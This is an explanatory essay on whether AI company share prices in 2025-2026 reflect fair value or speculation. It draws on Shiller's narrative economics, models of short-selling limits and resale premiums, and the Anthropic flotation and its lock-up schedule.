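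Fama also makes a weaker argument. He told Hartley that shares people had once called a bubble did fall, but later rose by much more than they had fallen. That doesn't show that the original price was fair. A share that takes 15 years to return to its old price has earned its buyer only dividends, when at 8% a year the money should have tripled.

The joint hypothesis problem makes it equally hard to prove any price wrong, including one that is too low, so it gives no reason to think that AI shares are fairly priced. Fama says that neither side has yet convincingly explained why the returns investors demand rise and fall. His argument does mean that high prices alone can't prove a bubble. In January, Robin Greenwood, a Harvard professor who has studied past booms partly in answer to Fama, told the public radio network APR (2026) that AI shares looked expensive and "early bubble", but he admitted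 that his warning signs were not decisive.

### Who defended AI prices in 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs argued in October 2025 that the market was not yet in a bubble. By its estimate, share prices implied implausibly high long-run dividend growth, but less than they had implied in 2000 or in the boom of the 1960s and early 1970s. The economist Nouriel Roubini, best known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, calls the bubble risk "vastly exaggerated" in his December column *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026).

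The simplest evidence that AI shares aren't overpriced is that profits have grown along with prices. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated with figures from October 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded at 19.0 times the next year's expected profits, slightly below its five-year average. Nvidia traded at about 18 times. If Nvidia paid out all its profit and buyers wanted a 10% annual return, its profit would have to grow only 4.4% a year forever to justify that price. Landoni and Wang also found that, on some measures, American companies outside the big technology firms were even more expensive, so enthusiasm for AI can't be the only reason for high prices. However, the whole index traded at 41 times its average profits over the past ten years, which is high by historical standards.

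Investors are not euphoric either. The money manager Fisher Investments points to gloomy headlines about AI. Stringham (2026) reports in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that a record net 38% of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 survey said companies were overinvesting.

The weak point in the argument from Nvidia's profits is that its revenue comes largely from the biggest builders of AI infrastructure, which may cut their spending. In the same survey, some 52% of the fund managers expected at least one of those companies to announce a cut within six months. If Nvidia's profit halved, buyers at today's price would have paid 36 times profit, not 18. In a March interview that Rogelberg (2026) reported in *One AI bubble has already burst*, John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics similarly doubted that AI companies could sustain their earnings,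 though he thought the bubble in AI share prices had already burst.

The argument for Anthropic's valuation has to be different, because the company has hardly any operating profit to compare with its price. The valuation depends on the wide range of possible futures in the last row of the table, and the low multiples on chip makers are not evidence for or against it.

### Could the shares be too cheap?

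If AI comes to do most paid work, much of the money employers now pay as wages will go to the owners of capital instead. Suppose that in ten years AI does half of the work people are now paid to do, which at current levels earns them about $30 trillion a year. If AI's suppliers kept a tenth of that as profit, they would earn $3 trillion a year and, at 20 times profit, be worth $60 trillion. In August 2026 the seven biggest technology companies were together worth $23.7 trillion, including their non-AI businesses.

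Investors would have to wait for the $60 trillion, which is worth about $23 trillion today if discounted for ten years at 10%. An investor who gives this future a 50% chance could justify paying up to $11.6 trillion for it, on top of what the companies are otherwise worth, and one who gives it a 10% chance could justify up to $2.3 trillion. The dispute over whether AI shares are cheap is therefore largely about how likely this future is. All these amounts would be larger if AI also increased total output.

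Some prominent valuations assume much less than this future. In Damodaran's best case, Anthropic has revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2036. If AI suppliers receive a fifth of the wages they save, that revenue implies $7.5 trillion in saved wages. Anthropic and two rivals of the same size would together save a little over a third of what the world's workers now earn.

AI shares could also deserve higher prices as a form of insurance. If AI makes workers poorer while AI companies prosper, the shares would help protect their owners against losing their jobs, and people accept low returns on insurance. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, a successful technology makes everyone richer, so shares that pay off only when it succeeds are poor protection against hard times. If buyers of the $125 share accepted a return of 6% instead of 8%, its price would double to $250. The effect is probably smaller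 in practice, because most shares belong to wealthy people who would gain from such a future anyway and have less need of insurance.

The weakest step in the case for higher prices is the assumption that AI companies would receive much of the income that goes to capital. The owners of capital could collect $30 trillion a year without much of it reaching the shareholders of Anthropic or Nvidia. It could go to landowners, power companies or firms that use AI, and competition could pass most of it to customers. Pástor and Veronesi themselves think that new technology benefits workers and consumers rather than producers in the long run. A government whose citizens had lost half their wages might also tax the winners heavily. An economy that grew that fast would probably have higher interest rates too, and at a discount rate of 15%, the $60 trillion is worth less than $15 trillion today.

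### What would count against fair pricing

Fairly priced shares can fall sharply on little news. In the last row of the table, the price drops by 19% if investors lower the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 40%. One disappointing model or delayed contract might be enough to change their estimate that much. Near the switch in Pástor and Veronesi's internet simulations, the new economy's yearly volatility exceeds 65%, or about 4% a day. At that volatility, a 10% fall in a day would happen about twice a year, but a 20% fall would almost never happen. It would therefore be hard to reconcile the model with a 20% one-day fall in a broad group of AI shares if investors had learned nothing new.

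By 19 October 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was about 24% below its June high, while the S&P 500 was still up for the year. This is rough evidence that chip shares did not fall because AI had become a risk to the whole economy, since other shares should then have lost value too, though less. Doubts about how long the cloud companies will keep buying chips explain the slump better, and they are also compatible with fair pricing.

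Investors learn from every set of accounts, so the part of a share price that comes from uncertainty should shrink as results accumulate. If several years of steady results left little uncertainty about Anthropic's growth and margins, but its shares still sold at a multiple that only a wide range of possible outcomes could justify, uncertainty would no longer explain the price.

As with the online advertising companies of 2015, the prices of all AI companies have to make sense together. Their combined fair value can rise with uncertainty about the size of the AI market, but not with uncertainty about which company will win it.

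## The case that the story of replacing workers drives prices

Fama's argument makes it hard to show that a price is wrong by studying the price, so supporters of the speculation view look at why people buy. They argue that investors have paid too much for AI companies because a simple story, that machines will soon do most paid work, spread faster than evidence about profits could.

### How economic stories spread

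Robert Shiller, who long disagreed with Fama about share prices, has done much to develop this idea. In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people want to bring up in conversation because it stirs emotions or seems to serve their interests. The narrative may be true, half true or false, and people who are unsure what to do may follow it like a script.

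Shiller borrows a model of epidemics from 1927 to describe how such a story spreads. Suppose a population of N people contains S who have yet to hear a convincing version, I who believe the story and pass it on, and R who have lost interest. The numbers change over time according to

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − fI

dR/dt = fI

where c measures how easily a believer convinces somebody new and f is the rate at which believers lose interest. Early on, a believer wins over about cN people a day and keeps at it for 1/f days on average, so cN/f determines how far the story travels. In Shiller's example N is 100, c is 0.005 and f is 0.05. The first believer convinces about ten others, and the story eventually reaches nearly everyone. If each early believer convinced only 1.4 people, it would reach about half the population. At 1.2 it would reach less than a third, and below one it would die out.

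These equations have no variable for whether an idea is true. Shiller concludes that an idea's long-run impact reflects how contagious it was at the start and is not evidence that the idea is correct.

The model also suggests why a boom might end without bad news. The number of believers stops growing when S, the number of people still unconvinced, falls to f/c, which is ten of the hundred people in the example. An investor who buys an overpriced share to resell it needs unconvinced people as future buyers, though Shiller does not draw this parallel.

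His best-documented case is the Laffer curve, the idea that tax cuts can raise tax revenue. Adam Smith had already made a similar point. The economist Arthur Laffer reportedly sketched the curve on a restaurant napkin for White House officials at a dinner in 1974, though he could not remember the event. The curve became famous only in 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the story of the dinner and the napkin.

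It is harder to show that stories move whole markets. Shiller and two colleagues found that investors thought a stock market crash was more likely if an earthquake had recently struck within 30 miles of them, which shows that irrelevant events can influence financial forecasts. But Shiller knows of no controlled experiment on stories and economic fluctuations, and he admits that the economy may shape the stories instead.

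The story of machines replacing workers long predates ChatGPT. Shiller (2019) lists nine recurring economic narratives, including one in which automation and AI replace almost all jobs, and treats the older fear of labour-saving machines as a separate narrative. He returned to the subject in a June 2026 essay, which Roytburg (2026) summarises in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*. Journalists blamed factory machines for the American downturn of 1957–58 and called it the "Automation Recession", though later accounts treat it as an ordinary slump. Shiller now worries that frightened households will spend less and cause a recession. This is a different danger from overpriced shares, though the households believe the same forecast as the people buying the shares.

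### When a technology produces a bubble

Most stories about new technology never cause a bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the management scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch name four conditions that make one more likely: uncertainty about who will profit, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology (pure plays), novice investors, and a story that leads many people to the same belief.

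The online toy shop eToys met all four conditions. In February 2000 its share price implied a value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than that of Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. Investors accepted its losses because they knew the "get big fast" story from other internet companies. The shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and eToys closed in March 2001.

Electric lighting shows how access to shares affects speculation. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, to great public excitement, but wealthy local businessmen financed his company and rarely traded its shares. In London, a company formed to exploit the same lighting system became part of a speculative boom in 1882. The London exchange listed smaller companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, while the New York exchange required payment the next day.

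Goldfarb has given AI 8 out of 8 on a scale based on these conditions. Three of them clearly apply. Nobody knows whether chip makers, cloud companies, labs or their customers will keep the gains, the story of AI replacing workers is widespread, and Anthropic's flotation has added a very large pure play to a market that already had Nvidia. The fourth condition, the presence of novice investors, is less certain. The economics newsletter econjared suggests that small investors' share of trading may be too low to push AI prices far from fundamental value for long.

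Goldfarb and Kirsch describe their four conditions as neither necessary nor sufficient for a bubble, so meeting all four is only a warning. Two of the conditions are also partly true by definition, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story. Their comparison with technologies that had no boom at all, whose history is covered later, is better evidence.

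### The world's wages as a market

The story of replacing workers is clearest in pitches to investors. Mechanize, a startup announced in April 2025, aims to automate all work and put its potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. The venture firm Sequoia Capital argued in October 2024 that companies selling AI agents sell work instead of software, so they should count the trillions of dollars that firms spend on services as their market.

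The ambition to replace workers came from the AI labs. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could erase half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that most white-collar work would be automated in 12 to 18 months. Roytburg reports that both have since walked back their timelines. Sam Altman of OpenAI now prefers to talk about tools that "augment and elevate people", according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse*.

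The economist Servaas Storm goes too far when he dismisses such forecasts of mass unemployment as unfalsifiable. A forecast with a date can be proved wrong, and Suleyman's will be easy to check. But investors have to set prices now, before they can check these forecasts.

Companies repeat the story in their filings with less detail. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) shows that the number of companies listed in mainland China that mention AI in their financial reports and investor briefings has surged since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A company can mention AI without spending anything on it. Anthropic's accounts are more informative. Its large customers spend a tiny share of their expenses on its models, which doesn't yet suggest that they are paying Anthropic the money they used to spend on wages.

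### From a task to a profit

An investor has to make four assumptions to get from the world's wages to a share price. For example, an insurance office might pay ten claims handlers $60,000 each, or $600,000 a year. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Step | What it assumes | Share that survives | Yearly amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | It works reliably on the firm's own cases, including the odd ones | 60% | $360,000 |
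| The job disappears | The firm can regroup the remaining tasks and the checking into fewer jobs, and wants to | Two-thirds | $240,000 |
| The wage becomes revenue | The supplier can charge for the saving | One-fifth | $48,000 |
| The revenue becomes profit | Computing, staff and taxes leave something over | One-quarter | $12,000 |

The supplier ends up with 2% of the original wages. On $60 trillion of wages, that is $1.2 trillion a year, about a dozen times the profit that Anthropic needs by 2031. But the four shares multiply, so moderate errors in each can greatly change the result. If every share in the table were half as large, the worldwide profit would be $75 billion a year, less than the $97 billion that Anthropic by itself needs. The $60 trillion also includes the pay of builders, nurses and farm workers, whose tasks software alone can't do.

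AI has made the first assumption much easier to accept, because models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The second assumption has less support. When Goldman Sachs surveyed more than 100 of its investment bankers in late 2025, they reported that only 11% of their clients were actively cutting employees because of AI, while 47% of the bankers said their clients mainly used it to raise productivity and revenue (Fortune, 2025). The payments company Klarna, which had boasted of replacing staff with AI, went back to hiring people so that customers could always reach a human. Whether the third assumption and much of the fourth hold depends on competition among suppliers, which is the subject of a separate explanation, the lost-gains view.

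A pitch that uses the wage bill as the market size leaves out all four steps. Most professional investors know this. Damodaran's forecast for Anthropic, for example, assumes far less than the world's wages. The speculation view requires only that enough buyers start their estimates too close to the top of the table.

### How the story gains its own evidence

In a boom, investors can treat a rising price as evidence for the story behind it. An investor who doubted that AI would replace workers when a company was valued at $500 billion may conclude at $1.5 trillion that other people must know something.

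The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that even rational people can copy one another into a bad decision. Suppose each of a hundred executives has privately studied whether to build an expensive data centre. Public information slightly favours building, but ninety-nine of the studies are unfavourable. If the one executive with a favourable study moves first, the second sees a rival build, reckons that the rival's study cancels out their own, and follows the public information. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and does the same. All hundred build, although their combined information weighs against it. Fear of losing customers to the first builder would make this more likely. The example fits the large cloud companies imperfectly, because they can see one another's revenue as well as spending.

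Newspapers may add to the effect. Greenwood and Stolborg studied past booms and found that coverage increased as prices rose, but fewer than 10% of articles used words like "bubble" or "overvalued", according to The Evidence-Based Investor. Press coverage of the AI boom, by contrast, has been full of bubble warnings.

Executives also provide evidence for the story when they attribute job cuts to AI. Companies blamed AI for 55,000 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, according to Allwork.Space (2026). *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the 2026 count passed 87,000 by early June. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 87,000 in five months is about 1% of the total.

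The count also depends on what companies choose to announce. Oxford Economics suspects some firms of presenting layoffs as good news to hide earlier over-hiring. AI can also cause layoffs without taking over anyone's work. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that some companies cut staff first to free up money for AI. These layoffs reflect the high cost of AI, but they enter the same statistics as layoffs in which software took over the work.

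### Share prices after AI layoffs

The larger counts don't support the common belief that share prices often rise when companies present layoffs as part of an AI strategy, though *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a study of social media, repeats it.

Goldman Sachs matched recent layoff announcements with company accounts and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons such as automation, and their shares fell by 2% on average (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). Their capital spending, debt and interest costs also grew faster than those of other companies in their industries, while their profits grew more slowly. Investors may not have believed the official explanation.

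Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by listed American companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or near zero. In earlier work, they also found no consistent gain from AI investment announcements. The payments company Block was an exception, as its shares jumped when it announced AI-related cuts.

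A third count looks much worse for the companies but is weaker evidence. Briefs (2026), a newsletter, summarises a CNBC tally of 23 firms that tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them traded below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average. That average leaves out the other ten firms, and if those had risen by 25%, all 23 would have fallen by 3% on average. The tally also measures each company over a different period and doesn't subtract the market's movement. It describes all 23 as members of the S&P 500, but the freelance marketplace Fiverr, which fell 54%, is not in that index.

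These results matter because, if the labour story is right, employers that replace workers with AI should become more valuable. Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $1 billion and has 10,000 employees who cost $100,000 each. If AI lets it cut a tenth of them without losing any business, its profit rises by 10%, to $1.1 billion, and its share price should rise by about the same percentage. A reaction near zero suggests that investors doubt the savings, expected them already, or think that rivals will make the same cuts and pass the gain to customers. Any of these weakens the case for paying a high price for AI suppliers because of layoffs. If competition prevents employers from keeping the savings, they will also have less to spend on AI.

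### The software sell-off of early 2026

The story of replacing workers also lowered some share prices. Software companies often charge for each employee who uses their product, so customers with fewer employees pay them less, and AI may also let customers build their own tools. Their share prices can fall without any loss of current profit. If investors want a return of 9% a year and expect a software company's payouts to grow by 6% a year forever, its price is about 33 times next year's payout. If they lower their growth estimate to 4%, the price falls by 40%, to 20 times next year's payout.

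Software shares had been falling for weeks when, on 3 February 2026, investors reacted to new add-ons that let Anthropic's Cowork assistant do legal and other office work. Software, financial and data companies lost about $285 billion in market value that day. Investors were responding to an actual product, so this part of the sell-off is compatible with the fair-price view, whether or not they overreacted.

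The second wave is better evidence that stories can move prices. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary market report from June 2028. In it, AI layoffs begin in early 2026 and at first raise profit margins and earnings, as investors hope, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 in October 2026. But laid-off workers spend less, and by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the index has fallen 38% from its peak. In a preface, which OODA Loop reprinted, the firm called the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

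Shares in many of the companies named in the fictional scenario fell sharply that Monday, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. The S&P 500 lost about 1% that day; the 38% fall was part of the scenario. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a piece of fiction had, perhaps for the first time, helped cause a fall in the market.

The essay was one of several influences on share prices that Monday. Anthropic said the same day that its tools could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, and shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, fell by about 13%. Investors were also worried about new tariffs. No study has cleanly separated the essay's effect from the effects of the other news.

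*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices and trading around three pieces of AI news that winter, using 8 providers of older business services, 16 financial firms and 7 other companies for comparison. Around 24 February, trading rose to about twice its normal level in both the service providers and the comparison group, so the excitement was general. Only some of the heavily traded shares fell steeply, so investors apparently still distinguished between kinds of business.

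Professional investors then spread the story further, even when they disagreed with it. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The asset manager Aberdeen Investments thought the essay's economics needed to be more coherent but added its own scenario, "AI eats all the jobs", to its forecasts. So far the real economy looks nothing like the fictional one, with American unemployment at 4.3% when Fox Business covered Shiller's essay in June.

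If the story of AI replacing workers made investors overpay for AI labs, it may also have made them underpay for software companies. Someone who holds the speculation view could therefore reasonably buy the software shares that the story has pushed down.

### When the story is true

People may repeat a story because they can see that it is true. Millions of programmers use AI tools and can judge for themselves how much work those tools do. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied within a year, and customers would not pay that much for a story alone. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) compares AI to Uber, which lost $33 billion in its first fourteen years while, in the magazine's view, a manufactured narrative kept investors interested. The evidence from AI's users and customers weakens that comparison. Uber has also since become profitable, and Anthropic has already had one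 quarter with an operating profit.

Share prices also react sensibly to news about the technology. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses weekly data on AI consumption to find the companies whose shares move most closely with AI use. These shares earned higher returns than others, and the gap was wider around major model releases, although much of it built up gradually between them. Investors may have been learning that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, or each release may have drawn new believers to the story of AI replacing workers. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

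Reactions to cheap Chinese models are more informative because they show which companies investors sold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the market's response to that model in January 2025 with its response to the later release of Kimi K3. Shares in the Chinese lab Zhipu fell 35.1% after Kimi K3, but Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which own large AI labs as well as other businesses, had no significant losses. Prices fell most for the companies a new competitor hurt most. Other news in the same days makes the comparison less clear, but investors following one crude story about AI would probably not have distinguished between these companies.

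The change of tone among AI executives is a small test of the speculation view. If investors had relied on Amodei's word about jobs, his retreat should have lowered the share price, yet Anthropic sold its stock above the price range it first proposed. Either investors had better reasons to buy, such as the company's growth, or they kept acting on the story without executives repeating it. Shiller allows for the second possibility, since people can go on acting on an idea after they stop talking about it.

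A true story can still support a wrong price, because the later steps in the inference from story to price may not hold. Toby Lenk, who ran eToys, correctly told investors that shopping would move online, but he couldn't show that the profit would go to eToys.

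## Why doubters do not bring prices down

Investors who see that a price is too high have a reason to sell, and their selling should bring it down. The speculation view therefore needs an explanation of why an error that some investors recognise can last for years. Economists have proposed four main reasons: doubters may own no shares to sell, buyers may pay extra for the chance to resell, traders may profit by waiting for others to sell first, and fund managers who doubt the price may lose their clients before they are proved right.

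### When only optimists set the price

An owner who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it. Anyone else has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. The lender charges a fee and can usually demand the share back at any time. A short seller's possible loss has no limit, because the price can keep rising, whereas a buyer can lose only the purchase price. Many investment funds have rules against short selling.

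In 1977 the economist Edward Miller worked out what happens if these obstacles keep doubters out of the market. Suppose five investors value a share at $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140. Only two shares exist, and each investor can afford one. The average estimate is $100, but the two most optimistic investors buy the shares at a price between $100 and $120. Below $100 at least three people would compete for two shares, and above $120 only one person would want to buy. The price would be the same if the most pessimistic investor thought the share was worth nothing.

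Stronger disagreement can raise the price even if the average estimate stays the same. With estimates of $20, $60, $100, $140 and $180, the price could be as high as $140. A larger supply of shares lowers the price. In the original example, the price falls to between $80 and $100 if an owner puts a third share up for sale or a short seller borrows a share and sells it. If an index fund has to hold one of the two shares at any price, only one is left for the five investors, and the price rises to between $120 and $140.

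Under the fair-price view, doubt about growth also raises prices, but the number of tradable shares doesn't matter. If a price falls when more shares become tradable and nothing else changes, that is evidence for Miller's explanation.

Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia argued in 1987 that investors who know doubters can't easily sell short can allow for the missing bad news and bid less. Prices are then right on average, although bad news takes longer to affect them. Miller's result holds only if buyers don't wonder why others aren't buying.

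Investors disagree about Anthropic. The lowest value New Constructs suggested before the prospectus was $144 billion, or about $9 a share based on 15.9 billion shares. On the first day of trading, the investment bank Needham set a target price of $150 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

### Anthropic's small supply of shares

A company's free float is the part of its shares that outside investors can trade. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the flotation at about 8.4% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares, or 1.127 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Lock-up agreements temporarily prevent most other holders from selling. Amazon, with nearly 15% of the company, and Google, with about 14%, probably have business reasons to keep their shares anyway.

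According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), directors, employees and former employees, except the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. The remaining shares become tradable in stages.

| Date | Shares that may become tradable | Running total | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, flotation | 1,127 million | 1,127 million | 8% |
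| 19 November, staff | 315 million | 1,442 million | 11% |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1,745 million | 13% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million | 15% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2,401 million | 18% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2,754 million | 21% |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1,700 million | about 4,450 million | 33% |

These are upper limits, because holders may choose to keep their shares. About 5,300 employees own shares worth a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of $44 million each. Someone with that much money in one company has good reason to sell some shares even at a fair price, so sales by employees would not show that they think the shares are overpriced.

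Some buyers care less about price than others. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). An analyst at the data firm PitchBook called such money "less sensitive to price" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). This is modest evidence that novice investors, one of the conditions Goldfarb and Kirsch list, are present.

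Index funds copy a published list of companies and must buy any company added to it, whatever the price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Nasdaq cut the wait for large new companies to join the Nasdaq-100 from three months to 15 trading days and dropped the minimum free float. Anthropic enters on 21 December. The S&P 500 still makes new companies wait a year.

Estimates of how much the Nasdaq-100 funds will have to buy range from roughly $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), to more than $12 billion, from JPMorgan. These amounts are 4% to 9% of the value of the shares sold in the flotation, at the 3 December closing price of $121.04. Staff and early investors whose lock-ups end on 15 December could sell about $37 billion of shares, at least three times as much. Index funds also lend their shares to short sellers,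 which weakens the effect of the funds' buying.

SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, has already been through this process. It sold shares at $135 in June 2026, and the price rose as high as $225. Index funds had to buy about $8.5 billion of the shares when the company entered the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. The first lock-up ended on 6 August and freed more than 900 million shares, which doubled the number available. The price fell nearly 14% the day before, then rose 2.5% to $110.92 by noon on 6 August, according to Condon (2026), *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell*.

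Miller's explanation predicts the fall if traders sold early to avoid the rush. The fall is also hard to explain on the fair-price view, because investors had known the date for weeks and should have allowed for it. But the day before the fall, SpaceX had published quarterly results showing a large increase in spending on AI. Such spending had already made investors nervous about technology companies, so the fall may have been a reaction to the increase.

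The end of an ordinary lock-up has a much smaller effect. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in American flotations between 1988 and 1997 and found that share prices fell by an average of 1.5% over the three days around the expiry. Trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. A small supply of tradable shares therefore doesn't usually inflate a price by much. The average is a weaker guide to companies that investors disagree about strongly, where Miller would expect the largest falls.

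Anthropic's share price has so far risen, whereas Miller's theory implies a fall. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports a gain of nearly 50% in the six trading sessions to 3 December, less than two weeks before the first large batch of locked-up shares was due to become tradable. Buyers may have expected index funds to buy the shares, or few holders to sell. A better test is whether the shares fall behind those of other AI companies as each batch becomes tradable. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned before the flotation that the lock-up expiries could contribute to a wider market fall.

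### Paying for the chance to resell

Miller's optimists believe their shares are worth the price, but in a model that Michael Harrison and David Kreps published in 1978, investors pay more than any of them thinks the shares are worth. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share's future dividends are worth $100. After next year's results, one group will raise its estimate to $120 and the other will cut its estimate to $80, and each group is equally likely to be the one that raises it. Each group is rich enough to buy all the shares, and nobody can sell short.

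Whichever group turns hopeful will pay $120 next year. Ignoring interest, everyone will pay $120 now, because a buyer whose group turns gloomy can sell to the other group. The extra $20 is the value of the chance to resell. Unlike the excess in Blanchard and Watson's reasoning, it doesn't have to grow every year, because new disagreements keep renewing it.

In 2003, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong traced such disagreements to overconfidence. In their model, each group trusts its preferred source of information too much, and the groups trade whenever the less optimistic one becomes the more optimistic. High prices, heavy trading and large price swings should then appear together. A small tax on trading would greatly reduce trading but hardly reduce the price.

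Anthropic's first weeks of trading fit this pattern. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, about three-quarters of the number sold in the flotation. The price opened at $111.50, closed below $83 within a week and then rose to $121 over six sessions. Large swings are also consistent with the fair-price view. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, shares in a new technology move by about 4% on a typical day near the switch, which implies about 10% over six days. Anthropic's gain was almost five times as large. Part of the difference arises because one young company's shares should swing more than a whole sector's, and because other AI shares recovered at the same time.

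A larger supply of shares should reduce the resale premium. The hopeful group may not be rich enough to buy all the shares, so sellers have to accept a lower price. Harrison Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong added this limit to the model in 2006 and found that the premium shrinks as lock-ups end. Short selling also reduces the premium. If next year's gloomy group can sell the hopeful group shares it doesn't own, the price moves back towards $100, and nobody today has a reason to pay $120.

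Supporters of the fair-price view can reply that heavy trading after a flotation is normal. Many people who receive shares at the offer price sell at once, and funds that received too few buy more. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to ask buyers what they think the dividends are worth. If most gave a figure well below the price they had just paid, the fair-price view would be hard to defend.

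### Valuations that nobody can bet against

Doubters have the least influence on the valuations of companies whose shares don't trade publicly. If an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a private company, newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion, even if every other investor refused to buy. People who think the company is worth half as much can decline the offer, but they can't borrow shares and sell them.

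The reported valuation may be too high even if the investor paid a fair price. New investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to get their money back first. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, giving it a reported valuation of $1 billion, and the company is equally likely to end up worth $1.5 billion or $50 million. The investor will receive $150 million in the good case and the whole $50 million in the bad one, which averages to the $100 million they paid. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, so the reported valuation is 29% too high. The error comes from treating every share as if it had the same protections as the newest ones.

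In a 2020 paper, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated the fair value of 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than fair value, and 14 were more than double it. By their estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

If private rounds had greatly inflated AI labs' valuations, those valuations should fall when the labs go public, because preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones and doubters can sell short. Anthropic's valuation did not fall. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note from June, Rolfes (2026) gave the company's private valuation as $965 billion and called its price "pending". That is about $61 a share for 15.9 billion shares. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 when it went public, and they have always closed above $80.

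This result supports the fair-price view, though Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast, and public investors have priced only a small part of the company. There is no such evidence yet for OpenAI, which is expected to go public in 2027. Until then, people who think it is overvalued can only bet against listed companies that depend on it, such as Oracle.

### Waiting for others to sell

A trader who is certain that a share price is too high may still do better by keeping the shares. In a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, traders discover one after another that a price has risen above fundamental value, but none knows how many others found out earlier. No trader is large enough to bring the price down alone, and it collapses only when enough of them have sold, so someone who sells early misses the remaining rise.

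A trader gains by staying as long as

h < (g − r)/β

where h is the chance that the price collapses in the next month, g is the monthly rise while the bubble lasts, r is the monthly return on safe bonds, and β is the share of the price that a collapse would wipe out. Suppose an overpriced share rises by 3% a month, bonds pay 0.3% a month, and a collapse would cost 40%. Staying pays until the chance of a collapse reaches 6.75% a month. As the bubble grows, a collapse costs more. At 60% the trader should leave once the chance exceeds 4.5%.

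Traders in this model need a signal of when others will sell, but it doesn't have to contain any information about the company. The fictional Citrini report may have worked this way in February, by showing investors that many others were worried about the same software and finance companies. A lock-up expiry is a clearer signal because everyone knows its date, so traders would try to sell shortly before it, as they may have done with SpaceX.

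The model could explain why prices did not collapse at once when so many fund managers in Bank of America's November survey said companies were overinvesting. But a manager can think that companies spend too much and still find those companies' shares reasonably priced. The model also assumes that other investors' buying pushes the price up, so it can explain how a bubble lasts but not how it starts.

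### Being right too early

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that fund managers may be unable to wait for a price to correct, because they invest other people's money. Clients can't easily tell a good manager who is early from a bad one who is wrong, and some withdraw their money when a fund has losses.

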